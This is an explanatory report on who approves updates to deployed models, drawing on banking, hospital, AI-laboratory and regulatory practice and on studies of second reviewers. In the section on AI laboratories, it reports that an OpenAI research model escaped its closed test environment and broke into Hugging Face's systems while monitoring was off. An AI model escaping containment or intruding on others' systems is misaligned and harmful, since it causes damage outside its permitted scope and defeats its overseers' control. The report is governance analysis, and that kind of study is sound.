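A model registry lists a model's versions and their status. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* describes a system in which marking a version as approved can start its release automatically. If someone later changes that status to rejected, the system reinstalls the latest approved version. But a company can write code that approves any version with a good enough test score, and the registry will then show "approved" even though no person looked at that version.

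The status also has to control what runs. In DataRobot's *Model deployment approval workflow*, a model labelled "needs approval" can still make predictions. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a stricter system, which checks each program as it starts and blocks unreviewed code and settings even when the employee releasing them is otherwise authorised. It also inspects running programs at least once a day. The lender could combine such a check with signed versions, so that its scoring system loads a model only if the model's hash matches an approval in the registry.

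### Releasing to a few applicants first

Even after approval, a new version may behave differently with live applications. Engineers therefore often release it to a small share of users first, a practice called canarying, and compare them with everyone else. In an example in Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. An overall rate that low is easy to miss, so engineers have to look at each version separately.

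The two versions should run at the same time. If the lender compared this week's approvals under the new version with last week's under the old one, it could think the new version had caused a difference that came from a change in applicants. The analyst should also know beforehand what would count as failure. Cloudflare requires each team to define its measures of success, the stages of the release and the steps to take if the release fails.

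Releasing updates in stages catches many ordinary software faults. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* reports that the company's staged process blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. Declines in a model's quality are harder to catch. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that sent some requests to the wrong servers from 5 August 2025. It affected about 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but a routine change on 29 August made it worse, and it reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September. The company was already releasing changes to small groups first, but its tests were too noisy to show the decline.

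A staged release helps the lender limit harm more than detect it. Suppose the version that cuts approvals for weekly-paid applicants from 70% to 60% had passed the review. Releasing it to 5% of 2,000 such applicants would cause about ten extra refusals, compared with 200 in a full release. But the analyst would see 60 approvals out of 100 instead of 70, and that number typically varies by four or five by chance.

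The lender can learn more by first running the new version on copies of live applications while the old version still makes the decisions. It can compare both scores for all 2,000 people without refusing anyone because of the new version, and it avoids the legal question of whether a small trial counts as a release. This test cannot show how loan officers react to the new scores, so a short staged release may still be useful afterwards. The lender should choose the first applicants for that release at random. Starting with its smallest loans, as Cloudflare starts some updates with its free customers, might expose poorer people to most of the risk.

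If monitoring finds a problem, the lender should return to the old version and investigate afterwards. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* explains that the company's system now keeps the last good file when it cannot read a new one. The lender's system would still be able to read a faulty model, so automatic rollback would need other triggers, such as a sharp fall in one group's approvals. A rollback changes only future decisions, so somebody also has to reopen the applications that the faulty version refused.

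### Emergency changes

Waiting for a second person can do harm. NIST tells organisations to weigh that risk where safety may depend on an immediate response, according to G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*. The lender could sensibly let any analyst on duty act alone to halt the model or restore the previous approved version. Neither action puts an unreviewed model into use, but someone must already have checked that the old version still works with current inputs, as Knight Capital's rollback shows.

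Installing a new, unreviewed version in an emergency is more dangerous. Google lets staff override its check during an outage, but they have to give a reason. The system keeps a link to a copy of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The lender could also make an emergency version stop running after two working days unless the reviewer has approved it. The later review should use the same tests and pass marks, or engineers will learn to call updates emergencies to get an easier review.

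People also need to practise. During Cloudflare's 2025 outages, only a handful of staff had emergency access, and some of its repair tools depended on the network that had failed. Cloudflare has since built backup routes for 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 people.

### One reviewer or a committee?

One reviewer can decide on the day the evidence arrives. A committee that meets every two weeks adds about a week on average, and more if it asks for another test. The wait is worthwhile when a change raises questions that no single person can answer. Moving the lender's threshold, for instance, affects expected losses, the treatment of different groups and whether what the lender has told its regulator is still accurate.

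NIST calls such committees configuration control boards or change advisory boards, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*. A related control requires these boards to include security and privacy representatives. In a spacecraft example from SPARTA's *CM-3(4)*, an engineer proposes a software patch, and an official, often from the mission assurance team, must approve its security impact before anyone packages it for upload.

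A single person can have a broad view too. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes launch coordination engineers, who work across many teams and act as neutral advisers. They are part of the reliability department, so they have less reason than a product's own managers to favour an early launch. For the same reason, the lender's reviewer should not report to the head of lending.

A single reviewer is clearly responsible for their decision, but in a committee, each member may assume that someone else has checked the difficult part. Separate approvals like those in Databricks' system reduce this problem because the legal team approves the legal questions under its own name. The team also doesn't have to wait for a meeting to do so.

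Most companies will need both arrangements and a way to sort changes between them. DataRobot asks users to rate a model's importance as critical, high, moderate or low, according to factors such as the number of predictions, the level of exposure and the possible financial impact. The lender could sort its changes like this:

| Change | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| New wording on an internal screen that officers do not use for decisions | One colleague |
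| Retraining on the usual data, with every pass mark met | The reviewer |
| A new data source, a moved threshold or a request to waive a pass mark | A committee from risk, legal and lending |
| Return to the previous approved version | The analyst on duty, with a review the next day |

The engineer who makes a change should not choose its category. The size of the edit is a poor guide. For example, Anthropic's prompt line contained only two short sentences. A better measure for the lender is how many past decisions the change would reverse. A change classed as minor should move up a level if it would reverse more than 1% of those decisions, or if the reversals are concentrated in one group.

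### Fitting the review to a model that retrains every night

A person cannot do all this carefully 365 times a year. The lender can let a copy of the model learn every night while the approved version keeps scoring applicants.

Under the first, the reviewer examines one candidate a month, which contains all the learning since the last approval. A human therefore still approves every version that goes live. But a month's changes arrive together, and Google recommends small releases because faults in them are easier to isolate and undo. The lender can make faults easier to isolate by keeping each night's copy. If the monthly candidate fails, the engineer tests the copy from the middle of the month to learn which half contains the fault, then repeats the process within that half. Five tests are enough to find the bad night among 30, provided the fault persisted once it appeared.

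Under the second option, the reviewer approves limits, and any nightly version within them goes live automatically. This resembles a predetermined change control plan. SLSA permits something similar for code, through an exception for a "trusted robot" that no single person can influence. Google says human review before release does not suit the rapid development of machine-learning code, so it uses other controls for that code. However, each nightly version is still an autonomous update.

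The limits must cover the incoming data as well as the results. A check on the share of missed instalments in each pay group could have stopped the payment company's file before training began. As the FDA recommends for medical devices, the lender should also guard against small losses that add up, by comparing each candidate with the last version a person reviewed, not just the previous night's.

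Setting the limits tightly enough is difficult. If the lender checked 20 groups every night and stopped whenever one fell by 2.6 standard errors, chance alone would stop the job on about 33 nights a year. Staff might begin to dismiss the alarms without investigating them. With a limit of 3.9 standard errors, false alarms would occur about once every three years, but the check would miss moderate real drops.

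Nightly release also leaves no time to watch a new version on a few applicants before the next one arrives. Cloudflare has good reason to accept such constraints, because attackers change their methods within minutes and its bot model has to keep up. The lender's evidence about defaults takes months, so it would lose little by choosing the monthly review.

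## How do banks, hospitals and AI laboratories organise the review?

The hypothetical lender's reviewer can refuse a release, but in real organisations the people who examine a model often only advise an executive, who decides and may want the launch. Large banks have validators, who test a model before the bank relies on it. Many hospitals have a committee that decides whether to switch on a vendor's product. At AI laboratories, senior staff assess a new model's risks and report to the executives who decide on its release.

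| Setting | Who examines the model | Who can stop it going live | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Validators, on the staff or hired | Whoever the bank gives that power | Supervisors can inspect the files; the public sees almost nothing |
| UK banks that use their own capital models | Independent validators | The person or committee that approves models | Supervisors can inspect the files and question a named senior manager |
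| US hospitals | A committee of clinicians and technical staff | The hospital, for its own patients only | Little, unless the hospital publishes a study |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Published test results and the work of selected outside assessors |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Internal teams and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and that officer | Published test results and summaries |
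| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Internal safety teams | Internal councils | Published test results |

### Effective challenge in American banks

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how many investments could fail together, and too few people inside the banks questioned the results, according to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, responded with guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they and a third agency replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

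Both documents are based on effective challenge, which means critical analysis of a model by experts who can get it changed. Under SR 26-2, these people need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change. At the lender, a data scientist whose bonus depends on the launch would lack independence, and an outside statistician whose reports the head of lending never reads would lack standing.

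Most of the challenge happens in validation. Validators first examine the model's design, assumptions and data. At the lender, they might ask whether a "missed instalment" in the payment company's records means that the borrower paid late. They then compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes and keep monitoring the model in use. The comparison, like the lender's nightly test, covers only people who received a loan.

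| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Guidance that examiners long treated as binding | Not enforceable |
| Before first use | Validation in proportion to the risk; temporary exceptions, with limits on use and a timeline for finishing | Validation generally comes first; a bank may use the model earlier in cases such as an urgent business need |
| Independence | Validators should generally have no stake in the result | Validators need enough independence to be objective, but rigour counts for more than organisational structure |
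| Changes to a model | Material changes need validation | How often and how much a model changes affects the timing and type of validation |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The biggest change, shown in the first row, is that a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring SR 26-2. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure from how examiners enforced the 2011 text. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

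That backstop might not help the lender's weekly-paid applicants. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and wrongly refusing a few hundred people is unlikely to endanger a large bank. The refusals could still break fair-lending law, which is separate from this guidance.

The exception for urgent cases has a precedent in SR 11-7, which also let banks postpone validation. But the 2011 text suggested a timeline for completing the work, whereas the newer one suggests informing the relevant people of the model's limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Without a deadline, an urgent exception can become permanent, though a bank can easily prevent this by setting its own.

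The 2011 guidance already said that banks should judge independence by actions and outcomes, and it did not treat separate departments as sufficient. The 2026 wording goes further in the same direction, which helps smaller banks that can't afford a separate validation team. It also makes an examiner's job harder, because judging the rigour of a review means going through the tests, which takes longer than reading a chart of who reports to whom.

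The row on changes matters most for a model that retrains every night. If the lender were a large American bank, it would validate the original model before first use, but it could treat each retrained version as the same model. A validator could have argued under SR 11-7 that the bad update was a material change, but SR 26-2 provides less support for that argument.

#### What the new guidance leaves out

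SR 26-2 covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it would apply to the lender's scoring model but not to a chatbot that helped applicants fill in their forms. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced plans to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

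A contributor to American Banker accepts that the old framework did not suit language models, but objects to removing it before there is a replacement. The contributor predicts that examiners will still ask a bank how it challenges its AI agents, and also notes that SR 11-7 was designed for a single model with a named owner and an independent validator, whereas one agent's output can become the next agent's input. A validator who approves each agent separately could miss an error that grows as it passes between them.

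#### The British rules

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its own principles in 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23. They have applied since 17 May 2024 to banks allowed to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A supervisory statement describes what the regulator expects and is not itself a legal rule.

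SS1/23 is firmer than SR 26-2 about who is accountable for the review. A bank must make a named senior manager responsible for managing its model risk overall. Validation has to be independent and continuous, and whoever approves a model should make sure someone acts on the validators' recommendations. A validator who objected to the lender's update could therefore hold a particular person to account if the bank ignored the objection.

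In both countries, supervisors can read a bank's validation files but rarely publish what they find. A refused applicant has no practical way to learn whether anyone reviewed the model.

### Hospital committees and their vendors

Hospitals mostly review models that somebody else built. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Among the hospitals that used them, 79% got at least some from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Only 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias.

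The survey covered testing in general rather than retesting after an update. Retesting is probably rarer, since a hospital that never measured the first version's performance has nothing to compare the second version's with.

A hospital's AI committee typically includes doctors, nurses, data scientists, and staff from the IT, legal and compliance departments. Duke University's health system has one of the better-documented processes. *A Framework for the Oversight and Local Deployment of Safe and High-Quality Prediction Models* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model has to pass a review before each new stage. After development, the model runs silently on live data, without affecting patient care. It then goes through a limited trial with clinicians before entering general use. Duke was managing 52 models this way at the time.

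This committee can refuse a model, and its members do not profit from selling one. They are therefore more independent of the developer than a bank's validators, who usually work for the same bank as the model's developers, but they are less independent of hospital executives who may already have paid for the model.

#### The sepsis model at Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the health records software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, clinicians noticed a sudden rise in alerts. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the model was raising false alarms. The hospital's AI committee stopped using the model, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

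The committee acted without waiting for the vendor, which shows the value of being able to switch a model off locally. But clinicians noticed the problem because the alerts were disruptive. If the model had stopped sending alerts instead, the committee might not have heard about the problem.

Researchers at the same hospital also tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from before the pandemic, 2,552 of which involved sepsis (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

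Epic's documents had reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. In Michigan the model scored 0.63, while random guessing would score 0.5. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. This is a fair point about the threshold for alerts, but moving the threshold does not change how the model ranks patients.

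In 2022 Epic released a new version of its model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. This probably makes the model more accurate, but it also gives each hospital a different model. A test at a hospital in Michigan is then weak evidence of how well the model will work at a hospital in Ohio, so the Ohio hospital needs its own review.

A hospital committee can hold back a vendor's update for a silent trial if the hospital installs new versions itself. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the new version may be making predictions before the committee meets, and the hospital can only switch it off. A contract can prevent this by requiring the vendor to give notice of updates and let the hospital stay on the old version for a set time.

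### Who decides on a release at an AI laboratory?

An AI laboratory reviews its own model, as a bank does, but no regulator has to approve the release. Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from the companies' published policies. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that these policies commonly include plans for internal and external oversight (METR, 2025).

#### OpenAI

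OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before a release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and the planned safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate.

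The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. In the framework's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A board committee can examine a decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group cannot refuse a release, so its work falls short of a pre-release review. The arrangement does have an advantage over a committee with a veto, because everyone can later tell who made the decision.

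OpenAI added earlier reviews after one of its research models escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into the stages of research, use by staff and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

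The move to staff use deserves its own review. In the research stage, OpenAI keeps the model in a closed environment. Once staff use it for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. A fault can then do damage even if the company never releases the model to the public.

#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, both decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Before going ahead, they must send the decision and the reports behind it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic revises this policy often, so the current text may differ.

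This resembles the four-eyes principle and gives an officer responsible for safety a say in the decision. The protection depends on whether that officer could refuse the chief executive and keep their job. Neither the board nor the trust has to approve the release, although directors who disagree with a decision can act afterwards.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. If a model has reached one of the framework's danger levels, Google may make it generally available only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. That body therefore has something closer to a real power to refuse a release than OpenAI's advisory group does. But the February 2025 version named several councils that might take part, so an outsider could not tell which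 one had approved a particular model.

### Are small updates, prompts and internal use covered?

OpenAI's framework applies to every major model the company plans to release, but to smaller updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". It also covers major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. An update that makes a model flatter users, like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, would not qualify, because flattery does not increase dangerous capabilities such as building weapons. OpenAI filled that gap with a later, separate promise to approve a model's behaviour before each launch.

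The criterion for small updates is also partly circular, because someone has to test an update to learn that it has unexpectedly increased a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, partly addresses this by providing for "lighter-touch" evaluations when the company releases an updated model. However, OpenAI says only that it "may" run them.

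Anthropic's 2025 policy counted small updates together. It required a full assessment once a model had become notably more capable, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. If each update raised effective compute by 20%, the eighth would cross that line. The policy also required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, whatever their size. This time limit is useful because it applies even if nobody notices a change.

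None of the three policies requires a safety review for a new system prompt alone. An edit like the ones that changed Grok's behaviour would need one only if it made a dangerous ability available or weakened a safeguard. Laboratories may have everyday rules for prompts, as Anthropic's several weeks of tests on one prompt line suggest, but these public commitments do not include them.

AI laboratories' policies have started to cover internal use. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to agents that only its staff use if they represent a substantial advance, and Google DeepMind extended its safety cases to large-scale internal use of some models in September 2025. A review at the point of release would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

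Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. A rule that sets the depth of a review by the expected danger can fail in the same way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that laboratories should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the training of a model by trial and reward. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases.

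Staff use can also reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. This supports a staged release, as long as the first stage is small and someone has the authority to end it.

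### What the EU code and California require

#### Four responsibilities in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Its Commitment 8 concerns who inside the company manages systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a company must assign. If the lender had to follow the code, it might divide them like this:

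- Risk oversight means supervising how the company manages risk. A committee of the lender's board could do this.
- Risk ownership means managing the risks that come from one's own part of the business. This would fall to the head of lending.
- Risk support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking on them, which would suit a chief risk officer.
- Risk assurance means telling the board, independently, whether the arrangements work. Internal auditors or an outside firm could provide it.

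The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The Commission's report focuses on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification.

In the code's example of an acceptable division of responsibilities, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. This addresses the conflict of interest, because the person checking the risk would not also be responsible for the launch. But the arrangement does not give that executive a veto over releases.

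OpenAI's governance framework assigns oversight under the EU code to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. It does not assign the other three responsibilities by name, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework. That document is a public summary, so the full version may be more specific. The directors in Dublin would oversee decisions made by the chief executive in San Francisco, and the summary does not state whether they could stop a release in Europe.

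#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires companies to publish and report. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and how it makes sure staff follow the framework. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

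The developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Each violation can cost the developer up to $1 million.

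SB 53 requires a company to follow its own published rules, but it does not require a second person or the state to approve a release. If a laboratory promised that its safety group would review every update and then skipped a review, California's attorney general could sue. A company that promised less would have fewer commitments it could be sued for breaking.

### Answering to those who want to launch

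The main criticism of these arrangements is that the reviewers work for the people who want to launch. OpenAI's leaders, for example, choose the Safety Advisory Group's chair and appoint its members for one-year terms. They could decline to reappoint a member who often advised against releases, without ever having to overrule the advice.

OpenAI's leaders also decide on changes to the rules, after a recommendation from the same group. Under the 2025 framework, the company had to stop developing any model with critical cybersecurity abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level, paused some of the training and announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, confirmed the critical rating and described stronger safeguards for a release. The rewrite broke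 no promise, because the 2025 text had said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model became so capable. But the case shows that a company can release itself from a rule of this kind by changing it.

Several changes in 2026 raised further doubts about independence. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace OpenAI's departing head of safety. Stan (2026) described this in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* as the latest in a long line of departures and disbanded teams. If that executive were also responsible for support and monitoring under the EU code, the arrangement would not match the code's example.

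In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. It told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, specialists in existing teams now hold these responsibilities. Specialists may know their subjects better, but someone still has to judge the model as a whole.

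Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees dismissed by OpenAI, wrote to the company's oversight bodies in autumn 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the way the company handled their dismissals made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. This is one side of a dispute in which they have an obvious interest. The concern is still relevant to any internal review, because staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to report a doubt they cannot yet prove.

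#### The laboratories' reply

The companies answer that their boards can intervene, that they publish their test results, and that employees have ways to raise concerns. At OpenAI, staff can ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. A company's own experts also know the model better than an outside examiner would and can test it weeks earlier.

The speed of review is also disputed. After reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, Johannes Heidecke, who then led its preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. Automated tests let a laboratory check more versions in less time, but OpenAI's did not catch the flattering update.

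OpenAI has gone furthest towards answering the criticism by inviting outside reviewers. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised such researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

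Unlike an internal committee, outside assessors can tell the public things that a company would rather not disclose. They still depend on the company for access, and the programme does not let them block a release. OpenAI's framework commits the company to publishing its reasons for a major release, but not the advice it received. If OpenAI also published how often its leaders had released a model against the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, outsiders could begin to judge the group's influence.

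## Do second reviewers catch errors, and when is the delay worth it?

No published study appears to have measured how often a second person catches a harmful update to an AI model. *Tampered ML* (2026) comes closest in method. It plants realistic design flaws in experiments from published machine-learning papers and tests whether AI models notice them. Human reviewers check only that each planted flaw is real and matters. Researchers could study the review of updates in the same way, by planting faults in candidate versions and counting how many a reviewer finds.

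The best evidence so far comes from software and breast screening, where a second person often checks the first one's work. It suggests that second reviewers catch a useful share of errors but still miss many. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how much damage a bad update would do and whether the second reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

### What code reviewers find

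*First Come First Served* (2022) tested whether the order of files affects a code review. In the experiment, 106 people reviewed code that contained two defects. About a third found neither, a third found one and a third found both, so the average participant found about one.

Older, more formal inspections did better. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites a study of an IBM system in which inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines of code and unit tests found 8. Inspection accounted for 82% of the defects found, but its true share must be lower because that figure leaves out the defects everyone missed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that reviews today are also lighter, with few reviewers, brief discussion and quick approval.

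*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 reviews of Google's Chromium OS that caught a security defect with 239 defects that slipped past review, to learn what distinguishes the two groups. The study cannot show how often review works, because the researchers found the first group by searching the text of reviews and the second in a database of bugs. The first group's 68% share of the total is therefore not a catch rate.

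The choice of reviewer seems to matter more than the procedure. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* summarises research in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, while changes to the process made almost no difference. The hypothetical lender would probably gain more from a reviewer who knows credit models than from a longer review form.

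These results apply well to the software around a model, such as the code that assembles a chatbot's prompt, but less well to retraining, where the reviewer judges test results instead of reading code. If nobody had broken the lender's results down by pay frequency, skill at reading code would not help the reviewer.

### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening has much better data. In several European programmes, two people read each mammogram. Even so, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some of the rest may have been invisible on the image or grown afterwards, so the readers did not necessarily overlook them all.

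*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews the main trials in which AI took over some of the reading. In one, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist working with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a plausible range from no change to 9% more. AI alone found about as many as two radiologists.

The largest randomised trial, MASAI, included 105,915 women in Sweden. AI sorted their mammograms by risk, sending most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. It also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using this system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. They had 44% less reading to do, and false alarms did not increase significantly.

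Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so the number that appear between screenings is a better measure of benefit than the number found. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI in MASAI, although the difference was not statistically significant. The trial gives some support to having a second person check only the risky cases. It can't show that the sorting alone was responsible for the result, because the AI also helped the radiologists with the cases they read.

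A second reviewer's correct objection is useful only if whoever settles the disagreement accepts it. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a British study, replaced the second human reader with AI on past mammograms from 50,000 women. Human readers then decided the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. Overall, the results were no worse than with two human readers, within a five-point margin. The arbitrators removed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also dismissed some of its warnings about women who later turned out to have cancer. OpenAI similarly launched its flattering update despite its testers' doubts.

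The lender should be cautious about applying these numbers to its own reviews. A radiologist reads thousands of images for the same disease, and later diagnoses reveal many of the mistakes. But a reviewer of credit models may assess a dozen candidates a year, and the next fault may be of a kind that nobody at the company has seen before.

### Does outside approval only slow releases?

The best-known evidence against review comes from Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who studied software teams for their 2018 book *Accelerate*. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes their main finding. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board took longer to deliver each change, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures, and the share of their changes that failed was no lower. The researchers concluded that such approval was "worse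 than having no change approval process at all".

DORA's *streamlining change approval*, from the research programme behind the book, reports the same result for 2019 and offers an explanation. Slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to fail. Board members may also be too far from the work to understand what a change will do.

This is a serious objection to a committee that meets every two weeks, but it does not settle the question for the lender. The finding is a correlation, and DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after they have had stability problems. Teams with fragile software may therefore be more likely to have a board, which would hide any benefit from it. A change also normally counts as failed when it disrupts a service and staff have to repair it, so a credit model that runs smoothly while refusing the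 wrong people would count as a success.

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while the work is under way, supported by automated tests, and says this can satisfy rules that forbid people to approve their own changes. According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant link with performance. The evidence therefore favours quick review by someone who understands the change, rather than approval by a distant board. However, a close colleague may share the assumptions of the person who made the change.

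### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same fault 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the time. Real reviewers are rarely independent, because some faults are hard for everyone. Let *p* be the share of faults each reviewer misses and ρ the correlation between their misses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always miss the same ones. The share that gets past both is

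*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.20 and ρ at 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. The share of faults that get through is three times the 0.04 given by simple multiplication.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

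A weaker second reviewer can therefore be the better choice. If the first reviewer misses 20% of faults and the second independently misses 40%, only 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% get past both. With a second reviewer who also misses 20%, but whose misses correlate with the first's at 0.5, 12% get past both.

Shared data is the most obvious source of correlation. If the payment company's faulty file also supplied the test results, it would mislead both the engineer and the reviewer. For that fault, the correlation would be close to 1, however careful they were. To avoid this, the reviewer could check a few dozen of the recorded defaults against bank statements.

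Deference has a similar effect. A junior reviewer who sees a respected engineer's approval first may look for reasons to agree, much as people do with a machine's advice. Reviewers can avoid this by writing down their own view before reading anyone else's. ScreenTrustCAD similarly kept the AI's results from the radiologists when it tested AI as a third reader. Adding this independent reader worked better than double reading alone.

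Reviewers may also rely on each other to catch faults. Suppose each would miss 20% of faults when working alone but misses 45% when sharing the job. Even if their mistakes are independent, about 20% of faults (0.45 × 0.45) get past both. The company then pays two people for the protection that one would have given alone. It can reduce the problem by giving them different questions. For example, one could trace the data while the other examines results for each group of borrowers.

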